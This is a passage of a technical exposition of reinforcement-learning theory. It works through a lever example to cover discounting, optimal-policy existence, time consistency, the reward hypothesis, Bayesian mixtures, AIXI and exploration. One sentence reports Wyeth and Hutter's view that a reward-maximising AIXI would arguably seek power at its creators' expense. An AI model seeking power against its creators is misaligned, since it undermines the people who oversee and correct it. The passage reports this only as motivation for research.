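A policy and an environment determine exactly one history distribution, but different pairs can produce the same distribution. For example, suppose a dull lever works like the ordinary one except that a press after a wait succeeds with probability only 0.1. If the agent always presses, both levers give a reward with probability 0.1 in every cycle, independently of the other cycles. A particular sequence of t rewards with n ones has probability 0.1ⁿ · 0.9ᵗ⁻ⁿ with either lever. The two history distributions agree on all cylinder sets, and therefore on every event, including events about infinite runs. No statistical test on the agent's record can distinguish the levers, however long the agent keeps pressing.

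Other policies reveal the difference, as their average rewards per cycle show.

| Policy | Ordinary lever | Dull lever |
|---|---|---|
| always press | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| alternate between waiting and pressing | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| flip a coin (from the second cycle on) | 0.225 | 0.05 |

Pressing every time is the best policy at the dull lever, but at the ordinary lever it earns only a quarter of the possible reward. The dull lever is a bandit, since its rewards depend only on the current action. An agent that always presses gets the same record from the dull lever, the ordinary lever and the fragile lever, which breaks at the first wait. It therefore can't tell from its record whether its past actions matter at all.

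In general, for finite or countable sets, two environments ν and μ have the same history distribution under a policy π exactly when

ν(e | h, a) = μ(e | h, a)

for every percept e and every history h and action a that occur with positive probability. If this holds, the product formula gives the same result for both, because any factor on which they differ comes after a factor of 0. Conversely, if the history distributions are the same, dividing the probability of hae by that of ha gives the same kernel value for both.

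Even a policy that occasionally waits may provide little evidence about which lever the agent has. The ordinary and dull levers behave identically until the agent first presses after a wait. If the probability that this ever happens is q, then the probability of any event differs by at most q between the two levers. When q is 0.01, a test that correctly identifies the ordinary lever 95% of the time will mistake the dull lever for it at least 94% of the time.

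The coin-flipping agent avoids this problem because its policy gives every action a positive probability after every history. Dividing the history distribution by the policy's factors therefore recovers the entire contextual form. For example, the history w0p1 has probability 0.2 at the ordinary lever and 0.025 at the dull one. Dividing by 0.25, the probability of the two coin flips, gives 0.8 and 0.1. Over an infinite run, the fraction of successes among presses that follow a wait is almost surely 0.8 at the ordinary lever and 0.1 at the dull one, which is enough to tell the levers apart.

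### Why claims about untried actions need the kernel

Choosing an action requires comparing what would follow from each available action, including any the agent's current policy never takes. If the agent always presses, its history distribution contains no information about what would happen if it didn't.

The environment's kernel fills this gap because it can be combined with any policy. To find out what alternating would earn, we keep ν and replace "always press" in the product formula with the alternating policy. The history w0p1 then has probability 0.8 at the ordinary lever and 0.1 at the dull one. We can also change a single action by following the usual policy up to some history, substituting another action there, and letting the policy continue from the resulting longer history.

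A joint distribution over actions and percepts doesn't allow this on its own. We can split any such distribution into a policy and an environment by dividing successive probabilities, but the values after histories that never occur remain arbitrary. Splitting the distribution for "always press" gives a reward probability of 0.1 for every press but doesn't determine what happens after a wait. We could fill in the missing values from the ordinary, dull or fragile lever, and multiplying the probabilities back together would give the original distribution in all three cases.

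This limit applies to any method that learns only from the agent's own record. Leike distinguishes on-policy learning, which estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, from off-policy learning, which estimates the value of a different policy. An agent that always presses can learn on-policy that pressing earns 0.1 per cycle. To learn off-policy what alternating would earn, it needs either to have sometimes pressed after waiting or to assume something about the environment that supplies the missing value.

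## Rewards over time and when an optimal policy exists

The history distribution gives the probability of each run but doesn't rank runs from better to worse. So far, we have compared policies mainly by their long-run average reward per cycle. This measure ignores delays, so an agent that waits a million cycles before alternating at the lever still averages 0.4. The plain sum of rewards can't distinguish alternating from constant pressing, because it is infinite for both. The general theory instead uses a weighted sum, with weights that shrink fast enough to keep the total finite.

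### Discount functions and the effective horizon

A discount function gives each cycle t a weight γₜ ≥ 0, and the weights have a finite sum. The total weight from cycle t on is Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + …. The most common choice is geometric discounting, where γₜ = γᵗ for some constant γ between 0 and 1, so Γₜ = γᵗ/(1 − γ).

An agent looks further ahead when the remaining weight runs out more slowly. Leike defines the ε-effective horizon at cycle t as the smallest k for which Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ ≤ ε, so at most a fraction ε of the remaining weight lies beyond the next k cycles. For ε = 0.01, the horizons of four discount functions are as follows.

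| Discounting | Weight of cycle t | Horizon at cycle 100 | Horizon at cycle 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | 0.9ᵗ | 44 | 44 |
| Subgeometric | e^(−√t) / √t | about 113 | about 942 |
| Power | 1/t² | about 9,900 | about 990,000 |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to cycle 20,000, then 0 | 19,702 | 9,901 |

(The subgeometric figures correct a missing factor of 2 in Leike's printed formula.)

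*General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) discusses the reasons for choosing one discount function over another. Geometric discounting suits an agent that dies with probability 1 − γ in each cycle and doesn't care what happens afterwards. A fixed lifetime requires knowing in advance when the agent will stop. With power discounting, the agent looks further ahead as it ages, which can make it explore more. In a bandit problem, a Bayesian agent with geometric discounting explores only up to a point, because the rewards from further knowledge would come too late to matter. Its regret can therefore keep growing in proportion to time, though a more farsighted agent can avoid this under certain conditions.

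### Value and its recursive equation

The value of a policy π in an environment ν after the history hₜ₋₁ is the expected discounted sum of the rewards still to come, divided by the remaining weight:

V(hₜ₋₁) = E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + … | hₜ₋₁] / Γₜ

If Γₜ = 0, the value is 0 by definition. The expectation uses the distribution that π and ν produce starting from hₜ₋₁, so it exists even after a history that cannot occur. Dividing by Γₜ normalises the value. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does the value, and a constant reward of 0.1 has value 0.1 at every age. Without this step, values would shrink towards 0 over time simply because less weight remains.

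To calculate a value, we separate the next reward from the rest and average first over the agent's action and then over the percept:

V(hₜ₋₁) = sum over a of π(a | hₜ₋₁) · V(hₜ₋₁, a)

V(hₜ₋₁, a) = sum over e of ν(e | hₜ₋₁, a) · (γₜ · r + Γₜ₊₁ · V(hₜ₋₁ae)) / Γₜ

Here r is the reward in the percept e. This pair is the Bellman equation. With geometric discounting, γₜ/Γₜ = 1 − γ and Γₜ₊₁/Γₜ = γ, so the value of an action in the second line becomes the expectation of (1 − γ) · r + γ · V(hₜ₋₁ae).

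The optimal value V*(h) is the least upper bound of the values that all policies achieve after h. It satisfies the same equation, with a maximum over actions instead of the average in the first line. This definition does not guarantee that a policy achieving V*(h) exists.

### The lever with geometric discounting

Two numbers describe the alternating policy at the lever. Let R be its value when the lever is ready and U its value when the lever is unready, as it is at the start. The agent waits in the unready state and presses in the ready one, so

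U = γR and R = (1 − γ) · 0.8 + γU

Substituting one equation into the other gives U = 0.8γ/(1 + γ) and R = 0.8/(1 + γ). The alternating policy therefore has value 0.8γ/(1 + γ) at the start, while always pressing has value 0.1.

| γ | Alternate | Always press |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.1 |
| 1/7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.267 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.379 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.398 | 0.1 |

Alternating is better when 0.8γ > 0.1(1 + γ), that is, when γ > 1/7. An agent with γ below 1/7 does better to take the poor reward now than to wait one cycle for the good one. As γ approaches 1, the value of alternating approaches its long-run average reward of 0.4.

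No other policy beats these two. Suppose γ ≥ 1/7, so that U ≥ 0.1. An agent that presses an unready lever once and then resumes alternating gets (1 − γ) · 0.1 + γU, which is at most U. An agent that lets a ready lever wait for another cycle gets γR, which is less than R. So U and R solve the equation for the optimal value. This equation has only one bounded solution, because the largest gap δ between two solutions must satisfy δ ≤ γδ, so alternating is optimal. For γ ≤ 1/7, a similar check shows that always pressing is optimal.

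### Why an optimal policy exists

Lattimore and Hutter prove that an optimal deterministic policy exists in every environment if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount weights have a finite sum, and the sets of actions and observations are finite. They assume for convenience that the history and the action determine the reward, but the argument also works for random rewards if the set of percepts is finite.

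The proof uses the fact that ignoring all rewards from cycle m on changes the value at cycle t by at most Γₘ/Γₜ, since no reward exceeds 1. So if two policies agree on every history they may face before cycle m, their values at the start differ by at most Γₘ/Γ₁, which tends to 0 as m grows. With γ = 0.9, two policies that agree for the first 44 cycles differ in value by less than 0.01, whatever they do later.

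Take a sequence of deterministic policies π₁, π₂, π₃, … whose values at the start approach the least upper bound V*. There are finitely many possible first actions, so infinitely many of these policies share one. There are also finitely many histories of one cycle, so infinitely many of the remaining policies agree on the action to take after each one. Continuing in this way fixes an action for every history, which defines a policy π. For every m, the sequence contains policies that agree with π before cycle m and have values as close to V* as we like. By the bound, π's value is within Γₘ/Γ₁ of V*. This holds for every m, so the value of π is V*.

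The first part is compactness, meaning that every sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to a policy. The second is continuity of the value. Lattimore and Hutter combine the two using the extreme value theorem, which also implies that a continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum. Stochastic policies can't do better than π because they are averages over deterministic ones.

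This policy is optimal from the start, but it may act badly after histories it never reaches. A policy that chooses an action a with the highest V*(h, a) after each history h is optimal after every history. By the equation for the optimal value, following this rule for n cycles and then acting optimally achieves V*. Using the rule after that too loses at most Γₜ₊ₙ/Γₜ, which tends to 0 as n grows, so the rule itself achieves V*.

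### What goes wrong without the conditions

A bandit with infinitely many arms has no best arm if arm n always gives reward 1 − 1/n. The proof fails at its first step here because no two of the policies "always play arm 1", "always play arm 2" and so on have the same first action.

Dropping the discount causes a different failure. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment that gives a single reward of 1 − 1/n if the agent first presses in cycle n, and nothing otherwise. Without discounting, pressing one cycle later is always better, but an agent that never presses gets 0. The policies that first press in cycles 1, 2, 3, … converge to the policy of never pressing, so compactness still holds. But their values converge to 1, while the value of never pressing is 0, so continuity fails. Discounting restores an optimum. With γ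 = 0.9, the agent should press in cycle 4, because waiting one more cycle would raise the reward from 0.75 to 0.8 but reduce its weight by a tenth.

Discounting doesn't guarantee that an optimal policy exists when rewards are unbounded. Suppose γ = 1/2 and the only reward is 4ⁿ, received for first pressing in cycle n. Its discounted value is 4ⁿ/2ⁿ = 2ⁿ, which doubles with each further cycle of waiting, so policy values have no finite upper bound.

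### How far the conditions can be relaxed

The range from 0 to 1 is mostly a convenience. Leike notes that multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant leaves the optimal policies unchanged, as long as the environment never stops producing percepts. So any bounded range works. Rewards may even grow if the weights shrink faster. For example, if the reward in cycle t can be as large as t, we can divide it by t and multiply its weight by t. With geometric discounting, the new weights t · γᵗ still have a finite sum.

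The set of percepts may be countably infinite. Choosing an action with the highest V*(h, a) only requires that a best action exist, and one always does when there are finitely many actions. With continuous actions, there may be no best one. Suppose the agent presses with a force x between 0 and 1 and gets a reward of x, except that full force breaks the device and gives 0. No force is best, even though the range includes its endpoints. A best action exists if the range is closed and bounded and V*(h, a) varies continuously with a. Leike suggests compact spaces of actions and percepts as a direction for further work.

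Even when no optimal policy exists, an agent can get within any ε > 0 of the optimal value if rewards are bounded and the weights have a finite sum. In the bandit with infinitely many arms, every arm numbered above 1/ε comes that close. Leike warns that a policy close to optimal at the start may not be close later. Suppose an agent at the lever with γ = 0.9 alternates for 44 cycles and then waits forever. At the start, its value is only about 0.004 below optimal, but from cycle 45 on its value is 0 instead of 0.379.

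The weights don't even need a finite sum if the environment's rewards shrink on their own. Lattimore and Hutter require only that the largest expected weighted sum of rewards any policy can collect from cycle t on, calculated at the start, tends to 0 as t grows. For example, suppose the lever breaks for good with probability 0.1 after every cycle, whatever the agent does. The expected undiscounted sum of its rewards then equals the expected sum of the ordinary lever's rewards with weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. The device with the single reward of 1 − 1/n violates the condition, because for every t some policy collects almost the full reward from cycle t on.

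The condition must cover all policies at once. An earlier version of the theorem, in *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), required only that each policy's own remaining reward tend to 0. The device with the single payment meets this weaker requirement, because a policy that never presses gets no reward and a policy that presses gets none after the payment. Yet the device has no optimal policy, so the earlier version of the theorem is false.

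### Keeping to a plan

An agent may abandon its own plans if the relative weight it gives to two future rewards changes as they get closer. Lattimore and Hutter recount that many people would rather have $50 in three years and three weeks than $20 in three years, but prefer $20 now to $50 in three weeks. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward after a delay of d weeks the weight 1/(1 + d), reproduces this reversal. Three years ahead, the $50 is worth 50/160, or about 0.31, and the $20 is worth 20/157, or about 0.13. Three years later, the $50 is worth 50/4 = 12.5 and the $20 is worth 20.

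The discount functions defined above avoid such reversals because the weight γₜ depends on the cycle t in which the reward arrives, not on the delay. The agent gives the reward of cycle 100 the weight γ₁₀₀ both in cycle 1 and in cycle 99. Only the divisor Γₜ changes over time, and dividing all values by the same number doesn't change their order. A policy that was optimal at the start therefore remains optimal after every history it reaches.

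Lattimore and Hutter prove that this is essentially the only way to be time consistent. They let the agent use a new list of weights in each cycle k. Its plans stay optimal in every environment if and only if each new list is proportional to the original one from cycle k on. If the lists aren't proportional, there are two cycles for which the later weight divided by the earlier one gives a different ratio in each list. The agent may then face a choice between a reward of 1 in the later cycle and a reward in the earlier cycle whose size lies between the two ratios. It prefers one option under the first list and the other under the second.

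Suppose the weights depend only on the delay, as they do in the hyperbolic case. After one cycle, every future reward is one cycle closer, so proportionality requires each weight to be the same multiple of the one before. Only geometric discounting satisfies this, as Robert Strotz showed for continuous time in 1955. Power discounting by date is also consistent, but its weights don't depend only on the delay.

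Inconsistency can leave an agent with no reward. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that gives full weight to the current cycle and the next one, and none to later cycles. It faces a device like the earlier one that gives a single reward, but here the reward is 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on for stopping in cycle 1, 2, 3 and so on. In every cycle the agent plans to stop in the next one, where the reward is slightly higher, so it never stops and gets nothing. Game-playing programs that look a fixed number of moves ahead discount in the same way. Lattimore and Hutter believe that this rarely causes serious trouble in games, presumably because few games reward delay like this. The lever doesn't cause trouble for an agent that looks two cycles ahead, which alternates correctly, but an agent that looks only at the current cycle always presses.

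Small deviations do little harm. Suppose an agent has normalised geometric weights with γ = 0.9, but plans only 44 cycles ahead and replans every cycle. Lattimore and Hutter's bound implies that the agent loses at most about 0.011, as measured by its first-cycle weights. *Generalised Discount Functions* (2017) tests the theory in simulation by adding arbitrary discount functions to Aslanides's AIXIjs software and comparing geometric, hyperbolic and power discounting in a small MDP. In these tests, an agent that knows the environment behaves as the theory predicts.

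An agent that knows its weights will change can plan for how its later selves will act. Lattimore and Hutter's example is a recovering alcoholic who pours the drink away in the morning, knowing that their preferences will be different in the evening. They treat the agent in each cycle as a separate player in a game and prove that the game always has an equilibrium, where no player gains by deviating alone. There may be several equilibria. On the device that gives rewards of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, the agent with the two-cycle window has two, one that stops in odd cycles and one that stops in even cycles. The theory doesn't determine which to choose, and Lattimore and Hutter count this as another reason to use consistent weights.

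### Rewards and utilities defined on histories

All these definitions take the reward from the percept, so the environment determines what the agent is trying to achieve. Dong and colleagues instead use a reward function on histories. Beechey and colleagues' function takes a history and an action, and the reward may come from the environment or from the agent itself. Their phones display the task instruction as part of the observation, so one such function can cover many tasks. The existence theorem still applies as long as the function is bounded, but what the agent has to learn changes. For example, if the designer rewards the agent for every wait at the lever and tells it so, the agent has nothing to learn about the reward.

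Wyeth and Hutter go further and assign a utility u to each whole infinite history. The value of a policy is then the expected utility of the history it produces, and a discounted sum of rewards is just one possible u. They want to model agents with a wider range of goals, partly because they think that AIXI, which maximises an external reward, would arguably seek power even at the expense of its creators. (They also give utilities to histories that end, for environments that may stop producing percepts.)

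The utility function u is assumed to be continuous, which guarantees that an optimal policy exists. Continuity means that for any infinite history ω, the highest and lowest utility among all infinite histories sharing its first n cycles both converge to u(ω) as n grows. A long enough beginning therefore determines the utility almost completely. A discounted sum with rewards between 0 and 1 is continuous because, after n cycles, the remaining rewards can change the sum by at most Γₙ₊₁.

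If the sets of actions and percepts are finite, continuity also implies that for every ε there is an n, the same for all histories, such that the utility can change by at most ε after cycle n. Otherwise, for some ε, there would be beginnings of every length whose continuations differ in utility by more than ε, and the cycle-by-cycle argument from the construction of the history distribution would give an infinite history at which u isn't continuous. This ε replaces Γₘ/Γ₁ in the existence proof, and the rest of the argument stays the same.

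The undiscounted single payment of 1 − 1/n violates the continuity condition. The history in which the agent never presses has utility 0, but each of its finite beginnings is shared by histories with utilities close to 1. Continuity is sufficient for an optimal policy to exist, but not necessary. The long-run average reward isn't continuous, because no finite beginning of a history constrains it, but alternating is still optimal for it in the lever example.

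A continuous utility u can be converted into rewards on histories. Let f(h) be the lowest utility of any infinite history that begins with h, and let the reward in cycle k be f(hₖ) − f(hₖ₋₁). These rewards are never negative, because extending a history can only rule out continuations. After n cycles they add up to f(hₙ) − f(h₀), which converges to u(ω) − f(h₀) by continuity. Since f(h₀) is constant, the undiscounted sum of rewards ranks policies exactly as u does. Suppose the utility is 1 if the lever pays at least once in the first ten cycles and 0 otherwise. The agent then gets a reward of 1 for its first success in those cycles and nothing for later ones.

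### When preferences reduce to a sum of rewards

In 2004, Richard Sutton put forward the reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Beechey and colleagues adopt it as an assumption. If rewards may depend on the whole history, the construction above shows that it is true for every continuous utility. The hypothesis is a much stronger claim for Markov rewards, which may depend only on what happens in the current step.

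*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), by Bowling, Martin, Abel and Dabney, gives axioms for this stronger claim. Four of them go back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern and concern lotteries, in which chance decides between outcomes:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
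- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one it prefers.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Together, the first four axioms imply that the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility u, but not that u is a sum of rewards. For that, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let A and B be two courses of events, and let tA and tB be the same courses preceded by a step t. The agent must be indifferent between a lottery that gives tA with probability 1/(1 + γ) and B otherwise, and a lottery that gives tB with probability 1/(1 + γ) and A otherwise.

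In terms of utilities, this means that u(tA) + γu(B) = u(tB) + γu(A). Rearranging gives u(tA) − γu(A) = u(tB) − γu(B), so the difference is the same for every continuation and depends only on t. If we call it r(t), then u(tA) = r(t) + γu(A), which is the recursive equation for an unnormalised discounted sum. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates the theorem informally as the claim that a Markov reward can represent a preference over policies if and only if the preference satisfies all five axioms. The result also assumes that preferences over policies match preferences over their outcomes after finitely many steps.

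The fifth axiom rules out some simple goals. Suppose an agent at the lever only wants to succeed at least once, so a course of events has utility 1 if it contains a success and 0 otherwise. After a success, nothing that follows matters, so u(tA) = u(tB) and γ would have to be 0. After a failure, u(tA) = u(A), so γ would have to be 1. No single γ fits both cases. The goal satisfies the other four axioms, so it isn't irrational, but the agent has to remember whether it has already succeeded. Wyeth and Hutter note that results of this kind typically rest on Markov assumptions that the general theory doesn't make.

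### Caring about what the agent never perceives

Rewards and utilities on histories can depend only on what the agent does and perceives, but people also care about things they will never perceive. For example, someone who leaves money to a grandchild wants the child to benefit, even though she will never observe whether the child does.

Suppose each press of the lever also hurts an animal in another room, and no percept ever reveals this. The lever has the same kernel with or without the animal, so the general theory treats the two cases as one environment. Under a utility on histories, each policy's value is the same in both cases, even if the agent would stop pressing once it knew about the animal.

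This is easy to repair when the environment is known. We can add a hidden state that includes the animal, define the utility on hidden states as well as histories, and then replace that utility with its expected value given the history. The resulting utility depends only on histories and ranks all policies in the same way. In this example, it subtracts a fixed amount for every press.

The repair works only for that environment, though, because the amount to subtract depends on whether there is an animal. An agent that doesn't know whether there is one would need a utility on hidden states and a probability for each case. No percept can change the odds between two cases with the same kernel, so the agent's choice would always depend on the probabilities it started with.

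## Unknown environments, and why actions are inputs and not evidence

An agent that doesn't know its environment can still calculate values if it gives a probability to each environment it considers possible. These environments form its environment class M, which is finite or countably infinite. A prior w gives each member ν a weight w(ν) above 0, and the weights sum to 1. Averaging the contextual forms with these weights gives the mixture ξ:

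ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = sum over ν in M of w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

In the running example, M contains the ordinary lever and the dull lever, each with weight 1/2. A press after a wait succeeds with probability 0.8 on the ordinary lever and 0.1 on the dull lever.

### The mixture is itself an environment

The mixture gives the empty sequence probability 1, because the weights sum to 1. It also meets the chronological condition. If we sum ξ over the last percept, each ν contributes w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ₋₁ ‖ a₁…aₜ₋₁), which doesn't depend on the last action, so the total doesn't either.

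Division then gives the kernel of ξ. Each ν's probability for t cycles is its probability for t − 1 cycles times its kernel value for the last percept, so

ξ(eₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ) = sum over ν of w(ν | hₜ₋₁) · ν(eₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ)

where w(ν | hₜ₋₁) = w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ₋₁ ‖ a₁…aₜ₋₁) / ξ(e₁…eₜ₋₁ ‖ a₁…aₜ₋₁)

The number w(ν | h) is the posterior weight of ν, its share of the probability that the whole class gave to the percepts so far. The mixture predicts each percept by taking the average of the members' predictions, weighted by these numbers, so a member counts for more if it predicted the earlier percepts well.

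Averaging the kernels with the prior weights in every cycle gives a different environment from the mixture. Suppose the agent waits, presses, waits and presses, and both presses succeed. The probability of these rewards is ½ · 0.8² + ½ · 0.1² = 0.325 under the mixture, but 0.45² = 0.2025 with averaged kernels. The mixture describes a device that picks a lever at random once, at the start, so the agent can learn from past rewards which lever it has. With averaged kernels, the device picks a new lever at random in every cycle, and past rewards carry no information about the next one.

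### Learning which lever it is

Suppose the agent waits and then presses successfully, so its history is w0p1. These rewards have probability 0.8 under the ordinary lever and 0.1 under the dull one. With equal priors, the posterior weight of the ordinary lever is 0.8 / 0.9 = 8/9. The predicted chance that the next press after a wait succeeds therefore rises from 0.45 to 8/9 · 0.8 + 1/9 · 0.1, or about 0.72.

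| History | Posterior weight of the ordinary lever | Predicted chance for a press after a wait |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| w0p1 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| w0p0 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| w0p1w0p0 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| any number of presses, no waits | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Each success after a wait multiplies the odds of the ordinary lever by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and each failure after a wait multiplies them by 0.2/0.9 = 2/9. All other cycles leave the odds unchanged because their outcomes are equally likely under both levers. An agent facing this mixture therefore only needs to remember its last action and the numbers of successes and failures after a wait.

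### Why the policy cancels

The posterior uses the contextual forms, but including the policy's probabilities makes no difference. The policy's factor in the history distribution ν^π(h) is the same for every ν. It therefore appears in both the numerator and the denominator of

w(ν) · ν^π(h) / (sum over ν′ of w(ν′) · ν′^π(h))

and cancels. If the agent flips coins, for example, the history w0p1 has probability 0.2 with the ordinary lever and 0.025 with the dull one, and 0.2 / 0.225 is again 8/9. Leike uses the same cancellation to derive how the value of a policy in a mixture depends on the values in its members.

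The agent may still choose its actions in response to earlier rewards. For instance, it could stop testing the lever as soon as a press succeeds. This doesn't bias the result, because the probability of stopping after a given history is the same for both levers and so cancels too.

The cancellation requires that the policy have access to the true environment only through the history. If someone who knew the lever had given the agent advice that wasn't part of the history, its actions would be more likely with one lever than with the other, so they would carry information about the lever.

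### Acting on the mixture

Since ξ is an environment, the definition of value and the existence theorem apply to it. A policy that is optimal for ξ is called Bayes-optimal. The value of any policy π in the mixture is the posterior average of its values in the members:

V_ξ(h) = sum over ν of w(ν | h) · V_ν(h)

The optimal value is at most the average of the members' optimal values, because the agent has to use one policy for all of them. The table gives values at the start for γ = 0.9.

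| Policy | Ordinary lever | Dull lever | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| always press | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| always alternate | 0.379 | 0.047 | 0.213 |
| alternate, but press forever if the first two presses after a wait both fail | 0.372 | 0.075 | 0.223 |
| best policy for each lever, if the agent knew which it had | 0.379 | 0.1 | 0.239 |

The policy that reacts to failures does better than either fixed policy. It loses a little at the ordinary lever, where two failures in a row are sometimes bad luck, and gains more at the dull one. The value 0.239 is an upper limit that the agent could reach only if it knew from the start which lever it had. Exploration needs no special rule here, because the value already includes both the reward a test gives up and the reward the agent can gain by using the result.

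AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for a particular prior over environments. The prior covers every environment whose contextual form a program can approximate from below, including those that may stop producing percepts. Each environment ν has a weight proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe therefore has about a thousandth of the weight. Program lengths depend on the programming language, or formally on the universal Turing machine, so there are many versions of AIXI with different priors.

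### Learning the value of one's own policy

Leike proves that a Bayesian agent eventually estimates the value of its own policy correctly. If the true environment μ belongs to the class, then for every policy π

V_ξ(hₜ) − V_μ(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

with probability 1, where both values are those of π and the histories come from π interacting with μ. This is on-policy convergence. The proof has three steps.

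1. The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is w(μ) · μ. So ξ^π(h) ≥ w(μ) · μ^π(h) for every history, and the same inequality holds for every event. In particular, any event that has probability 0 under ξ^π also has probability 0 under μ^π.
2. A merging theorem, of a kind that goes back to David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962, then applies. Given the history so far, the two distributions over the entire future grow together. The largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event tends to 0, with probability 1 under μ^π.
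3. The normalised sum of discounted rewards lies between 0 and 1, so its two expectations differ by at most that largest difference.

Counting bits shows why the inequality in the first step forces the mixture to learn. The true lever has prior weight 1/2, so the mixture gives any sequence of rewards at least half the probability that the true lever gives it. A code based on the mixture therefore needs at most one bit more than a code based on the true lever, however long the run. If the mixture kept mispredicting by a fixed amount, its expected excess would eventually exceed one bit. In general, the excess is at most log₂(1/w(μ)) bits, so an environment with a small prior weight may take longer to learn.

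The theorem does not imply that the posterior converges to the true environment. If an agent always presses the lever, the odds between the ordinary and the dull lever stay at 1 to 1 forever, but the agent still predicts its own rewards perfectly.

### When the true environment is missing from the class

The first step of the proof requires w(μ) to be positive. This is the realizability assumption, and without it learning can make good predictions worse. Suppose a press after a wait actually succeeds with probability 0.45, the agent always alternates, and its class still contains only the ordinary and dull levers. At first, the mixture predicts 0.45, which happens to be correct. But after 45 successes and 55 failures, the odds of the ordinary lever are 8⁴⁵ · (2/9)⁵⁵, or about 50,000 to 1. The prediction moves to 0.8 and stays there. With γ = 0.9, the agent then estimates the value of alternating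 from the unready state at 0.379, but the true value is 0.213.

Adding the true lever to the class with any positive weight would fix this. A countable class can't contain a lever for every real success probability, but it can contain one for every probability that a program can compute. Leike considers realizability a weak assumption if the class is as large as the class of all computable environments. He argues that current physical theories are computable and that nothing suggests the universe isn't. However, the members of a large class have to share a total weight of 1, so most of them get very little.

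### Actions the agent never tries

On-policy convergence concerns only the policy that the agent follows. Suppose the ordinary lever is the true one, but the agent gives it a prior weight of only 0.03 and the dull lever 0.97, with γ = 0.9. Even if waiting once revealed the lever immediately, it would be worth at most 0.03 · 0.379 + 0.97 · 0.09, or about 0.099, where 0.09 is the value of one wait followed by constant pressing at the dull lever. Always pressing is worth 0.1, so the Bayes-optimal agent presses. A press doesn't change the posterior, so the agent faces the same choice in every cycle and presses forever. It estimates the value of its own policy correctly, but it could earn almost four times as much with a different policy.

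Leike shows that a bad prior can make AIXI stick to almost any behaviour. Neither more time nor a larger class of environments helps. He starts with a computable deterministic policy π and pairs every environment ν with a copy that behaves like ν as long as the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. The dogmatic prior, as Leike calls it, moves a fraction 1 − ε of each environment's weight to its copy. While the agent follows π, each environment and its copy predict the same percepts, so no evidence can distinguish them. Deviating is therefore worth at most ε · 1 + (1 − ε) · 0 = ε. As long as the agent expects more than ε from following π, it never deviates.

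Even without such a prior, a Bayes-optimal agent explores too little for some environments. Laurent Orseau proved that if the class contains all computable environments, there is always one in which the agent's value eventually stays 1/2 below the optimum. The proof, as Leike presents it, uses on-policy convergence. In one environment, a safe action gives a reward of 1/2, while exploring loses almost all the reward within the agent's effective horizon. If the agent explored infinitely often, its value estimates at those times would have to converge to the true value, which is close to 0. But the agent always gives this environment at least its prior weight, so it always expects at least a fixed positive value from playing safe. It must therefore stop exploring at some point. Another environment in the class behaves identically until then, but afterwards exploring leads to a reward of 1 in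 every cycle. The agent never discovers this because it no longer explores.

The remedy is to explore more than the policy that is optimal for the mixture does. Leike proves that if a Thompson sampling agent makes a new draw once per effective horizon, the expected gap to the optimal value tends to 0 in every environment of a countable class. In the lever example, where the ordinary lever has prior weight 0.03, the agent draws the ordinary lever about once in 33 draws, alternates for a while and discovers that waiting increases its reward.

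### One distribution over actions and percepts

The mixture treats actions as inputs. An alternative is to treat the whole record as one sequence of symbols, and to let each hypothesis predict the agent's actions along with the percepts. To see the difference, take a simpler lever whose past doesn't matter, and two hypotheses with equal priors:

- High payoff: the agent presses with probability 0.9, and a press succeeds with probability 0.8.
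- Low payoff: the agent presses with probability 0.1, and a press succeeds with probability 0.1.

If we condition on a press in the ordinary way, the press favours the high-payoff hypothesis by 9 to 1, and the predicted chance of success is 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.73. If we instead treat the press as an input, the weights stay at 1/2 and the prediction is 0.45.

The gap widens as the agent acts.

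| | Press as evidence | Press as input |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance that the first press succeeds | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Effect of a successful press on the odds of high payoff | times 72 | times 8 |
| Effect of a failed press on the odds of high payoff | times 2 | times 2/9 |

Each time the agent presses and gets nothing, the failure multiplies its odds on high payoff by 2/9, but treating the press itself as evidence multiplies them by 9, so the odds double. If it pressed forever and never succeeded, it would become certain that pressing works 80% of the time.

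The figure of 0.73 is correct for an observer watching someone who knows how well the lever pays and tends to press only when it pays well, but wrong for an agent that chose to press for reasons unrelated to the payoff. The observer and the agent can have the same joint distribution, so the distribution alone doesn't determine which prediction to use.

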